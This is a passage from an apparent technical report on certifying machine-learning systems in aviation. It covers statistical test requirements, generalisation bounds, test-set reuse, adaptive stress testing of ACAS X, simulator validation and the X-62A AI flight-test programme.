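Suppose the first version of the runway detector works only in the four kinds of light in the table, and the airline then wants to use it at night. Adding a fifth kind of light adds five million combinations to the full grid but only 65 new pairs, which ten well-chosen tests could cover. The team would need far more than ten night images to train the detector and measure its accuracy. It would also need to confirm that the ConOps and the OD include night landings.

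The daytime images and their labels stay valid as long as the camera and the labelling rules do not change. If the team finds that the existing detector already works at night, the old results still apply to each daytime condition. If the team retrains the detector on night images, it has to rerun the same daytime tests.

The overall score changes either way, because the proportions have changed. A detector that finds 99% of runways by day and 90% at night would score 97.2% overall if a fifth of landings were at night. If the model is unchanged, Wiesbrock's reweighting gives that figure without repeating any tests.

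Changing the task can make old labels out of date. When LARD moved to airports with several runways, Bougacha and colleagues had to decide which runways in an image to label. They now label every runway whose approach path contains the aircraft and mark runways just outside the limits separately as "Extended ODD". An image from the first version might show a parallel runway that nobody labelled, because the task was to find only one. The image would still be usable, but it would need to be relabelled.

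Adding a parameter takes more work than widening the range of an existing one. If the team widens the range of glide angles, a program can sort the existing images automatically, because each one comes with the aircraft's position. If the team adds runway surface as a parameter, with the values dry, wet and snowy, the full grid triples to 60 million combinations, and none of the existing images has a label for the surface. Synthetic images from LARD's fair-weather scenes presumably all show dry runways, but someone has to look through the real footage and label it.

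## How much test data can prove, and what repeated testing costs

Even a dataset that covers the whole ODD contains only a sample of the inputs a model will receive in service. A team can use statistics to turn results on that sample into an upper limit on how often the model will fail. How tight the limit is depends on how much data the team has and how often it has already used them.

### Rare failures need long tests

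Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is exp(−*pT*). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, testers must run the system long enough that a system with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of not failing. That takes *T* = ln(20)/*p*, or about 3/*p* hours without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the required test time rises to about 4.7/*p* hours.

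| Level | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3 days |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 10 months |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 82 years |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

Nobody can test a new system for long enough to demonstrate the failure rates required for levels A and B. Engineers calculate the rate for hardware from the reliability of its parts and how they back each other up, but rely on development assurance for software.

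A system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A level C system with half the permitted failure rate would still fail at least once in 78% of these ten-month tests. The test hours also come from a single version of the system. If the developers later retrain the model, they have to start again or explain why the old hours still count.

### From missed images to missed signs

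Developers usually measure a model's errors per image, but safety targets apply to flights or flight hours. A frozen network is always right or always wrong about a given image, so its failures are not random. Its error rate in service depends on how often each kind of image appears, and the effect of an error depends on how the rest of the system handles it.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the model's target from the system's target. The example system is an emergency braking system that reads "no entry" signs through a camera and warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft. The pilot is already looking out for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to allot the sign detector 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight. An aircraft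 meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this figure, which allows the detector to miss two signs in 10,000.

The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the software around it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The detector therefore fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *m*, the chance of missing the sign is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of

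C(12, *i*) × *m*ⁱ × (1 − *m*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This reaches the limit at *m* = 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires *m* to be at most 0.1, which gives a chance of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be part of a detector that misses one sign in 20,000.

The acceptable miss rate also depends on the detection threshold. By the same formula, the network could miss about 17% of images if the software required five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. A lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work.

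The weak point is the assumption that the misses are independent. At 30 knots, with the sign visible from 85 metres and three seconds for the pilot to react, the system has little more than a second to collect its 12 images. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides the sign in the others too. Suppose the network misses half the images for one sign in a hundred and slightly under 10% for the rest, keeping the average at 10%. The detector would then miss about 39 signs in 10,000, nearly 20 times the limit.

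Pai accepts that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements, which engineers would have to verify on realistic sequences. This is sound as long as they also test the requirement for whole signs, because meeting the requirement for single images does not guarantee that the system meets the one for whole signs. By the 3/*p* rule, they would need about 15,000 separate encounters with signs, with no misses.

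Pai also calculates how many images are needed to measure the network's own error rate, using Hoeffding's inequality. If a team tests one model on *n* independent cases, the chance that the measured error rate is off by more than *e* is at most

2 × exp(−2*ne*²)

The team needs 26,393 images for a tolerance of 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The inequality makes no assumption about how common each kind of image is, as long as the test images come from the same mix as those in service, but it often requires more data than necessary. If the true error rate is close to 10%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 6,800. Both figures are for independent images, so 12 frames of one sign provide much less evidence than 12 images of different signs.

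### Generalisation bounds

Hoeffding's inequality works for a test set because the developers chose the model without looking at the test data. It does not work in this form for the training data, because training fits the parameters to those examples. A generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data, therefore has to allow for every model that training could have produced.

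If there are *k* possible models, the chance that at least one has a misleading score is at most *k* times the chance for a single model. This limit is called the union bound. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible versions. A team using the union bound would need about 110 billion training examples to guarantee the network's error rate to within one percentage point.

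In theory the parameters can take any value, so *k* is infinite and the union bound is useless, as *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains. Theorists therefore measure how flexible a type of model is instead of counting its versions. One measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that the model could sort into two classes in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, *R*, which reflects how well the model's errors can be made to match a series of coin tosses. With probability at least 1 − *d*, the gap between the true error rate and the training error rate is at most

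2*R* + √(ln(1/*d*) / (2*n*))

For a network large enough to memorise any set of labels, *R* is one half. The bound then allows a gap of 100 percentage points, which is the largest gap possible, so it provides no useful limit.

Networks often do much better than this. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* describes early experiments with simple functions. In some of them, the error fell exponentially as the number of examples grew, while the VC bound falls only in inverse proportion to that number. But good average results on simple functions do not give an applicant for certification the guarantee they need.

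More recent bounds don't depend on the number of parameters. Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved one that depends instead on the distances between training and test examples and on the size of the network's weights. Their calculations on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, agreed with the theory. For deep networks, however, their construction works only if the training set has no more examples than there are numbers in one input, which for MNIST would mean at most 784 images.

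EASA studied the subject with Daedalean, which develops avionics based on neural networks. Their first joint report, published in March 2020, introduced the W-shaped process and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. In its slides on the report, EASA called a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. It noted that the work depended on assumptions and a specific use case, and that the results still had to be generalised.

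*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) deals with keeping the guarantee valid on the aircraft. The system has to check that its inputs still come from the distribution the developers planned for. Without that check, even a tight bound would apply only to the test conditions.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP project, updates the first report's survey of bounds and tries several on aviation tasks. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights gave better values to models that generalised worse. The contractors recommend adding statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

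With a large vision network, an applicant therefore depends on the test set, which can be very small. MLEAP's original set of lightning-damage photographs, for example, had 28 images for training, six for validation and three for testing. The target was 95% accuracy, but a model that got all three test images right could still have a true error rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing 95% accuracy at the same confidence level takes at least 59 independent test images with no errors.

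### Two pipelines for aircraft structures

Some of the most complete statistical work in aviation concerns models that engineers use on the ground. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-step process that Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid developed for checking such models. Its example is a network that replaces slow simulations of stress in a fuselage. The network uses 26 inputs, such as the loads on a panel and details of the manoeuvre, to predict how close the panel is to each of six kinds of failure, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (very low risk).

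The engineers first check the split between training and test data. They sort the data into about 800 groups by category, such as the part of the fuselage. They then measure how far each test case is from the nearest training case in its group, and compare that with the usual distances between training cases. Unusually close test cases make the test too easy, and unusually distant ones lie where the network had little training data. At least 95% of the test cases must fall between these extremes.

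For one kind of failure, the network's predictions on about a million test cases matched the true values almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). But there were two problems that an average error rate would not have shown. Very large errors were much more common than a bell curve would predict, and some made a panel look safer than it was. The errors also varied much more at four of the stringers, the lengthwise stiffeners of the fuselage, than at the others.

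Lacasa and colleagues therefore use prediction errors on data kept out of training to set a margin for each prediction, then check the margins on further data. About 95% of the true values fell within the margins, as intended. They also calculate separate margins for different inputs and outputs, and recommend the range where all of these overlap as the most conservative choice. This seems to be a mistake. The widest range would be the conservative choice, because the overlap is narrower than any of the individual ranges and so will contain the true value less often.

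Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, applied several of these checks to a model that predicts how many flights a part of a wing will last before a crack appears. Their data covered 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft, seven types of mission and four degrees of local stress concentration, a total of 1,064 combinations before filtering. For each place, they used five mission types for training, one for validation and one for testing.

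The model first predicts stresses from flight conditions such as speed, altitude and fuel weight, then uses those stresses to predict two kinds of damage. One comes from the large change in load between the ground and the air, which happens once per flight, and the other comes from gusts and manoeuvres. Dividing the number of flights by the total damage gives the fatigue life.

| Prediction | Mean error | Median error | Largest error |
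|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the ground-air-ground cycle | 8.1% | 3.7% | 81% |
| Damage from gusts and manoeuvres | 9.5% | 4.9% | 202% |
| Fatigue life, all cases | 11.4% | 3.6% | 425% |
| Fatigue life, 1,000 to 1 million flights | 4.0% | 2.9% | 18% |

The largest errors affect parts that would last more than a million flights, where they hardly matter. For shorter lives, Ladrón and colleagues give a margin of 13.5% either side of the prediction, which contained the true value in 95.24% of test cases. Their confidence interval for that share is 88% to 99%, consistent with 80 successes in 84 cases. This interval is probably optimistic, because many of the cases share a location and mission and differ only in stress concentration. The error measure also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although only overestimating a part's life is dangerous.

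The proximity check flagged three of 121 test cases as too close to the training data and eight as too far away. The average error was 0.8% for the close cases and 10.2% for the distant ones, so the check does find cases that distort the result. Ladrón and colleagues conclude that their split is adequate, but only 91% of the cases passed, below the 95% that Lacasa and colleagues require. The split also allows the same mission to be test data for one place on the wing and training data for another. The results therefore provide little evidence about performance on an eighth type of mission, which an operator with new routes would want to know.

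Both groups also used some of their data twice. Ladrón and colleagues tuned their networks on the validation set and then used it to calculate the 13.5% margin. Lacasa and colleagues suggest looking for regions with large test errors, adding training data there and retraining. This is a good way to improve a model, but the old test set is then no longer independent of the model.

### Testing again on the same data

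If a team tests 32 versions of a detector on the same 1,000 images, and all have a true accuracy of 95% and unrelated errors, the best will score about 96.4% by luck. Reporting that score would overstate the detector's accuracy, even though no version was trained on the test images. The problem is worse if the team also uses each result to decide what to change next. Cima and colleagues therefore want such comparisons carefully controlled.

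Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show how much extra data would make up for this. For *k* possible models, the chance that any measured error rate is off by more than *e* is at most 2*k* × exp(−2*ne*²). Setting this equal to an acceptable probability *d* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*e*²)

If the developers finish all their models before the first test, *k* is the number of models. If they use each result to build the next model, *k* has to include every model they might have built. After the first test, they build one model if the result was a pass and another if it was a fail. Each of those models has two possible successors, so the number doubles every round. Over 32 rounds, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³¹ = 2³² − 1 possible models. Feedback more detailed than pass or fail creates more branches.

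The table uses a tolerance of one percentage point (*e* = 0.01) and a 0.1% chance of being wrong (*d* = 0.001).

| Use of the test data | Possible models | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 38,000 |
| 32 models, all fixed in advance | 32 | 55,000 |
| 32 rounds, developers learn only pass or fail | 2³² | 149,000 |
| 32 rounds, developers see the score to the nearest percent | about 101³¹ | 750,000 |
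| 32 rounds, a new test set each time | 32 | 1.8 million in total |
| 32 rounds, developers see the exact score | about (*n* + 1)³¹ | 2.3 million |

Each additional pass-or-fail round requires only about 3,500 more cases, so reusing a test set can take far fewer cases than replacing it. The figures are worst-case guarantees. A real team will usually mislead itself much less, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how far it has been misled.

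A tolerance of one percentage point is also far too coarse for many safety targets. Durand and colleagues suggest a notional limit of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. If a model must complete the test without a miss, the formula becomes *n* = ln(*k*/*d*)/*p*. With the same 0.1% risk, one model needs 69,000 approaches, 32 models fixed in advance need 104,000, and 32 pass-or-fail rounds need 291,000. A detector with one-tenth of the allowed miss rate would still fail the longest of these tests about 95% of the time, so the team would need a larger test that tolerates a few misses.

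### Ways to save test data and what they cost in aviation

The simplest remedy is to use new test data for each round. A simulator can easily generate this data for a neural ACAS X, but not for a runway detector that needs real images. Suppose 100 aircraft each make four landings a day, and count each approach as an independent case, even though flights to the same airport in the same weather are not fully independent. Collecting 55,000 cases would take about four and a half months, and collecting 1.8 million would take about 12 years.

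The team can also limit what developers learn from each test. Durand and colleagues already want a separate group to keep the test set, and that group could tell developers only whether a version passed. Withholding the details conflicts with normal aviation practice, in which engineers have to investigate a failed test and write a problem report. A developer who doesn't know that the detector failed in snow also can't do much to fix it. One compromise is to keep two sets, an open one that developers can study every day and a sealed one for versions they hope to release. If investigators need to open sealed cases, they can move those cases to the open set and add new sealed ones. The team has to collect and label enough data for both sets.

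A "reusable holdout", which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, enforces the limit automatically. A program compares the model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, it returns only the training score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. Large networks often score nearly 100% on their training data, so the scores would differ almost every time and the program would soon reach that limit. Comparing the held-out score with the score on an open test set would probably work better. The testers would also have to record the random numbers so that an inspector could reproduce the result.

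The system closest to agile validation is ease.ml/ci, which Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues presented in 2019 as a continuous-integration tool for machine learning. Developers write a condition for accepting a new model, such as being two percentage points more accurate than the old one, with a tolerance of one point. They also state how reliable the decision must be and how many versions they expect to test. The system calculates how many labelled cases this requires, tests each version they submit, and warns them when they need a new test set.

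Developers who see every result need the larger test set, which allows for 2³² possible models. If the results go to someone else instead, 32 versions count as only 32 models. In a third setting, the developers see the results but retire the test set as soon as a version passes. Every result until then is "fail", so they could have followed only one path, and 55,000 cases are again enough for 32 attempts. This would suit the slow cycle in the DLR framework, where a team needs one good version to submit for certification and then has years to collect the next test set.

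Renggli and colleagues also reduce the amount of labelling needed. Two successive versions usually agree on most inputs, and where they agree, the correct label doesn't affect which version is more accurate. People therefore need to label only the inputs where the versions disagree. For some common conditions, this and other shortcuts cut the number of labels by up to a factor of 100, to around 2,000 per test.

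An aviation team would benefit less from this. If the authority has set an absolute limit on missed runways, the team has to show that the new detector meets it, not only that it is better than the old one. That means also labelling the cases where both versions agree, since both may be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and match the conditions in service, and the program cannot check either assumption. The program would probably also need tool qualification unless someone checks its decisions.

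## Searching for failures in simulation and in flight

A large random sample shows how often a system fails, but it is a slow way to find out how the system fails. The FAA's simulations of ACAS Xa included nearly six million encounters generated from a statistical model of American air traffic. About one in 5,700 ended in a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To study 50 near collisions, an engineer would have to simulate nearly 300,000 encounters.

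Random simulation finds so few failures because a dangerous encounter usually requires several unlikely events to happen in a particular order. Even if two pilots could only climb, descend or stay level each second, a 40-second encounter could unfold in about 10³⁸ ways. By the 3/*p* rule, a team would need 30 million random simulations to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million encounters.

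### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe a method they used on the FAA's validation team for ACAS X. A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulation and gets a reward for causing failures, with a higher reward for more likely failures. Likelihood matters because almost any system will fail if another pilot dives straight at the aircraft at the last moment, and designers learn little from such a failure.

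The simulator models each aircraft's sensors, collision-avoidance system, pilot and movement, and updates them once a second. It draws the starting positions from the model of American traffic and keeps them fixed during a search. The simulated pilots obey every advisory, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program, so the group could not examine its internal workings. The search method does not require that access and would work in the same way on a neural network.

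The disturbances are the pilots' manoeuvres. Before an advisory, the search controls how each pilot turns, climbs and changes speed. During an advisory, the pilot climbs or descends as instructed, and the search controls only turns and speed. The search controls these manoeuvres indirectly, by choosing the seed for the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds produce the same encounter, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying them from the start.

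The reward for an encounter with *n* steps is

ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ + *E*

where *p*ᵢ measures how likely the manoeuvres at step *i* are. *E* is a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a near collision. Otherwise it is minus the closest distance between the aircraft, which tells the algorithm whether it is getting warmer. Adding the logarithms ranks encounters in the same order as multiplying the likelihoods. The bonus must be large enough that the algorithm prefers an unlikely near collision to a likely miss. Once it has found one, it looks only for likelier ones, so a near miss at 400 feet counts as much as an actual collision.

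Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the seeds it has tried. Each iteration simulates one encounter:

1. The algorithm starts from the beginning and follows branches it already knows. At each one it picks the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*m*), where *Q* is the average reward that followed that seed, *N* is the number of visits to this point, *m* is the number of times it has tried the seed, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours seeds it has rarely tried.
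2. It sometimes tries a new seed instead. A limit on new seeds makes it return to promising ones, and after 100 visits to a point it will have tried only about 25.
3. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it adds that point to the tree and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It updates the average rewards along the path and keeps a copy of the best encounter so far.

### What the search found in ACAS X

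The group searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and found near collisions in 18. In a separate comparison on a laptop, random simulation with the same computing time found none. The group also found near collisions in 25 of the 100 three-aircraft encounters it searched.

| Near collision | What goes wrong | Can the designers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Badly timed crossing | The aircraft swap altitudes before a pilot responds, so the lower one climbs towards the other | The system reversed its advice, but too late |
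| Fast turn combined with a fast descent | The aircraft meet much sooner than expected | The combination is very unlikely in practice |
| Manoeuvre against the advisory | A pilot flies the wrong way before starting to comply | The system already resolves most such cases |
| Sudden climb or dive | One aircraft heads for the other just as they are about to pass | Earlier advisories would help but would also cause more unnecessary ones |
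| Conflicting messages among three aircraft | All three receive the same advice and none gets out of the way | Yes, and the developers were working on it |
| Aircraft trapped between two others | It has no room to climb or descend | Possibly not |

Most of the near collisions had several causes. The conflict among three aircraft is probably the most useful result, because it reflects a flaw in the design rather than unlucky pilot behavior. The ACAS X developers already knew about the flaw, but the search found it without being directed toward it.

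The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately makes the pilots behave badly and can miss possible near collisions. The three-aircraft encounters are even more artificial, because they all start with the aircraft heading for the same point. The simulator also leaves out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots before any advisory, so Lee and colleagues think sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts.

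To compare ACAS X with TCAS, the group ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds. They rewarded the algorithm for a near collision in one copy and penalized it for one in the other. The algorithm searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. Only ACAS X failed in 28 paths, and only TCAS failed in 39.

Lee and colleagues find this reassuring, since random simulations also favour ACAS X. But the paths are not independent, because up to ten can come from the same starting positions. The 28 paths came from ten encounters and the 39 from 22. The random simulations are better evidence of overall safety. In the FAA's three sets of encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

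The search is more useful for explaining the difference between ACAS X and TCAS. ACAS X issues advisories later, which avoids many unnecessary ones but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. TCAS more often reversed its advisories at a bad moment. In one case the aircraft crossed in altitude three times because each pilot's response came after the situation had changed.

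### Turning failures into regression tests

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Failures found by adaptive stress testing make good regression tests, because the team can save the starting positions and the seeds and replay the encounter on every later version. They should also save the manoeuvres, because if someone changes the order in which the simulator draws its random numbers, the old seeds will produce a different encounter, and the test may pass even though the original failure remains.

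The replay also unavoidably changes if the new version gives different advice, because the aircraft then follow different paths, so one successful replay proves little. A retrained network may have learned to handle that exact encounter but still fail if the intruder starts 50 feet higher, so the team needs to test variations too. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes an earlier tool, Surrealist, that does something similar for drones by reproducing a real flight in simulation and then generating harder versions of it.

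Some failures should not become tests that the next version has to pass. If one aircraft dives toward another that is only seconds away, there may be no advisory that could prevent a near collision. The team could keep such a case, record why it was accepted, and check only that later versions do not let the aircraft get closer.

The paired search can also look for failures that a change has introduced. The new and old versions run in separate simulators, and the algorithm searches for encounters in which only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues suggest this use but demonstrate the method only on ACAS X and TCAS. Searching this way would be especially valuable after retraining a neural network.

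Improving one part of a system can cause problems in another. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025) compares three versions of a drone system that finds a marker and lands on it. In simulation, the first version landed successfully in only 24.67% of flights, mostly because it hit obstacles. The second had 31% fewer collisions and used a neural network that missed fewer markers, but it failed slightly more often during the landing itself. The third had by far the best landing rate, but its new avoidance system caused new failures, for example when the drone could not follow a sharp corner in the planned route.

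A set of old failures is a poor basis for statistics because it contains only cases that someone searched for. The regression tests therefore belong with the open test data, separate from any sealed set.

### Searching with fewer simulations

Even a guided search needs thousands of simulations, and a simulator that renders realistic images is slow. Several newer methods therefore train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the simulator's results, and use it to decide which simulations to run.

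*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate model to estimate the probability that a neural-network runway detector will fail in each combination of conditions. The method then picks new tests to explore conditions where the estimate is uncertain, to locate the boundary between success and failure, and to find the most likely failures. Each test needs to record only whether the detector failed, not by how much.

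Unlike adaptive stress testing, the method also estimates the overall failure probability. It takes extra samples where failures seem likely, then gives each of them less weight to compensate. This needs far fewer samples than random sampling, but if the surrogate has missed a whole region of failures, the estimate may be too low.

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) tries to reuse one surrogate for several drone missions. The surrogate is a neural network that predicts how close a drone running the PX4 autopilot will come to an obstacle. The method converts each new mission to a standard position and direction, treating a flight past an obstacle to the north as the same problem as a flight past one to the east. The paper also provides simulation results for more than 2,500 obstacle arrangements. The conversion should work well for geometry, but a steady wind or a low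 sun would break the symmetry.

Similar methods can guide retraining as well as testing. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) deals with a vision network that helps a drone land. Each round of retraining and validation takes a lot of computation, so the method uses the numbers of successes and failures so far to choose the settings for the next round.

Other transfers to aviation have been proposed but not yet carried out. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, recommends OpenSBT, an open-source search tool that researchers have validated on automatic emergency braking in cars. Instead of searching for traffic situations in which the braking system fails, the tool could search for radio jamming that misleads a drone's navigation. The search algorithm would probably need little change, but someone would have to build a credible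 simulation of jamming.

### Comparing the simulator with reality

A simulator can waste developers' time by producing failures that would never happen, and it can also miss failures that would occur in a real flight. Developers can learn which parts of the simulator to trust only from measurements taken in real flights.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes developmental flight tests in which crews fly a small number of scripted encounters. The aircraft must stay safely apart, so the tests cannot include the near collisions that matter most. The tests' purposes include checking the simulation tools and getting pilots' first reactions, but not proving that the system meets its safety requirements. If the simulated and real aircraft respond alike in safe encounters, the developers have some reason to trust the simulator's results for dangerous ones.

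Certification by analysis uses the same reasoning. A manufacturer calculates a result instead of measuring it in a ground or flight test. According to an article from the software company Siemens, the FAA accepts either a test or an analysis that tests have validated, and the model must be accurate or err on the safe side. DLR's *Strengthen acceptance of simulation-based certification* adds that the manufacturer must show that the model includes all the relevant physics and account for the remaining uncertainty. Aerospace America describes the FAA's and EASA's acceptance of certification by analysis as limited.

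DLR tried the approach on the flaps of the Airbus A320, with certification authorities on the team. In Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026), DLR board member Markus Fischer said that the virtual results agreed with existing tests, and that manufacturers have to test more at first to gain trust. The savings therefore come later, once an analysis has proved accurate for similar designs.

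Flaps are a favourable case because engineers know which physical quantities affect them, can measure those quantities in flight, and can make a structural calculation conservative by assuming higher loads. Choosing a conservative test image is much harder. Thicker fog makes a runway harder for a person to see, but a network might fail in light haze because of a texture that no one thought important.

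Bougacha and colleagues observe that earlier work on camera-based landing usually relied on private data or a single simulator and rarely gave details of the ODD. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether the results would carry over to another airport.

A direct check would be to record a real approach, render the same approach in the simulator from the same camera positions, and run the detector on both. *Bayesian Safety Validation* suggests a version of this in which pilots fly some of the tested conditions that are safe to fly, and engineers compare the outputs. If the detector finds the runway in both images, the engineers should also compare its confidence and the position it reports, because it can be correct in both by very different margins.

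*FalconWing* (2025) compares real and simulated landings on a small scale. The researchers landed a light indoor aircraft by camera ten times, with powder on its wheels to mark where it touched down, then simulated landings from the same ten starting positions. The simulated aircraft landed successfully every time, on average 0.37 metres from the centre of a two-metre-wide runway. Comparing touchdown points is useful for checking the landing system as a whole, but less useful for checking the images fed to the network, because steering corrections can hide errors in them.

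### The X-62A programme

NASA flew neural networks as part of an aircraft's flight controls between 2006 and 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the networks improved pitch control when the aircraft had structural damage. Results were mixed when control surfaces were faulty, and the pilot and the network sometimes worked against each other and set off a rolling oscillation. NASA started a new project in 2009 to find adaptive controls that engineers could verify more thoroughly.

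The best-documented case of rapid change in flight is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. An upgrade in 2022 allowed it to carry AI agents, which are programs that fly the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents fought simulated opponents at long range, and others practised dogfighting under Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by the military research agency DARPA.

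In September 2023 an ACE agent flew against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places the 21 flights before the dogfights, so the full total may be higher. The 21 presumably include some of the 12 flights in December 2022.

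The average is nearly 5,000 changed lines per flight. The Munich group cites a norm of 15 lines per person per day for Level C software, at which 100,000 lines would take one person about 30 years. The comparison is rough because the Air Force may have counted the same line several times and did not have to produce civil certification evidence. The line count also doesn't measure how much the agents changed, since retraining can alter every parameter of a network without changing its code.

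How soon engineers could fly a change depended on what they had changed. AFRL reports that engineers switched from one programme's agents to another's in minutes, and that updated agents flew again within hours. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives 14 hours as the shortest time for an update. The Washington Times (2024) describes daily retraining and overnight reprogramming. Engineers could load an agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off.

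### What kept the aircraft safe

The team could move this fast because it did not change the aircraft's existing safety system. That system of "safety trips", which the Air Force proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft gets too close to one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test had been rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16. Calspan, the contractor for the experimental control system, says its software runs alongside the original flight-control computer without replacing it.

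Safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but he doesn't report how many automatic trips occurred, so it is hard to tell how often the agents stayed within the limits on their own.

The engineers also increased the difficulty gradually. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks, and finally head-on passes within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft. The agents had to routinely behave safely in simulation before any live flight.

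At first, the simulation's rules did not penalise overloading the aircraft's structure. The agents regularly beat human pilots in simulation, but they could win with a turn that might have broken the wings. The team added structural limits before the flights. No amount of practice in the original simulator would have corrected the mistake, which makes it a good example of a validation error.

Flight data then improved the simulations. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a model of the X-62A made from measurements at various flight conditions. Engineers fitted a simple model at each condition, including the delays in the aircraft's response, and combined these into one model. Such a model is most reliable near the conditions where measurements were taken.

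### Later Air Force tests

Later tests have used more realistic tasks. In Have Remy, announced in February 2026, agents from Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A to evade simulated missiles in more than 100 test points. The company says its engineers tested updates within hours and used the flights to make the simulation match the aircraft's behaviour. The Aviationist (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the team went through the whole loop of training and flying once or repeatedly.

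*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) criticised the X-62A for its cost, for not using real sensors and for lacking uncooperative opponents. The HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026 addressed the criticism about sensors. Agents used live data from an infrared pod to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026).

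A parallel set of tests, HAVE HOLIDAYS, added an agent from an outside supplier and new rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users. Kohler writes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the teams finished all ground testing for both programmes within three months. That is fast for new equipment, but updating an agent on equipment already approved for flight takes only hours.

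The Air Force has also begun to move beyond a single research aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 modified under the VENOM programme. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the modification leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The next stage is to test several agents and, later, several aircraft together.

### Why this is weak evidence for passenger aircraft

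James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that the X-62A can test very immature software that "may perform poorly" without really putting the crew at risk. This is the aircraft's main strength for testing, but also the main reason its record provides little evidence for certification. A safe flight is evidence mainly about the safety trips and the pilots, because a flight with a bad agent would also be safe if they stopped it in time.

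Twenty-one flights is also very few by the standards of civil aviation. If each flight had lasted an hour and a half, with the same unchanged agent and no failures, the flights would show by the 3/*p* rule, with 95% confidence, only that the agent fails less than about once in ten hours. Even Level D allows no more than about one failure in 1,000 hours. In fact the team kept changing the software, so there is even less evidence for any single version.

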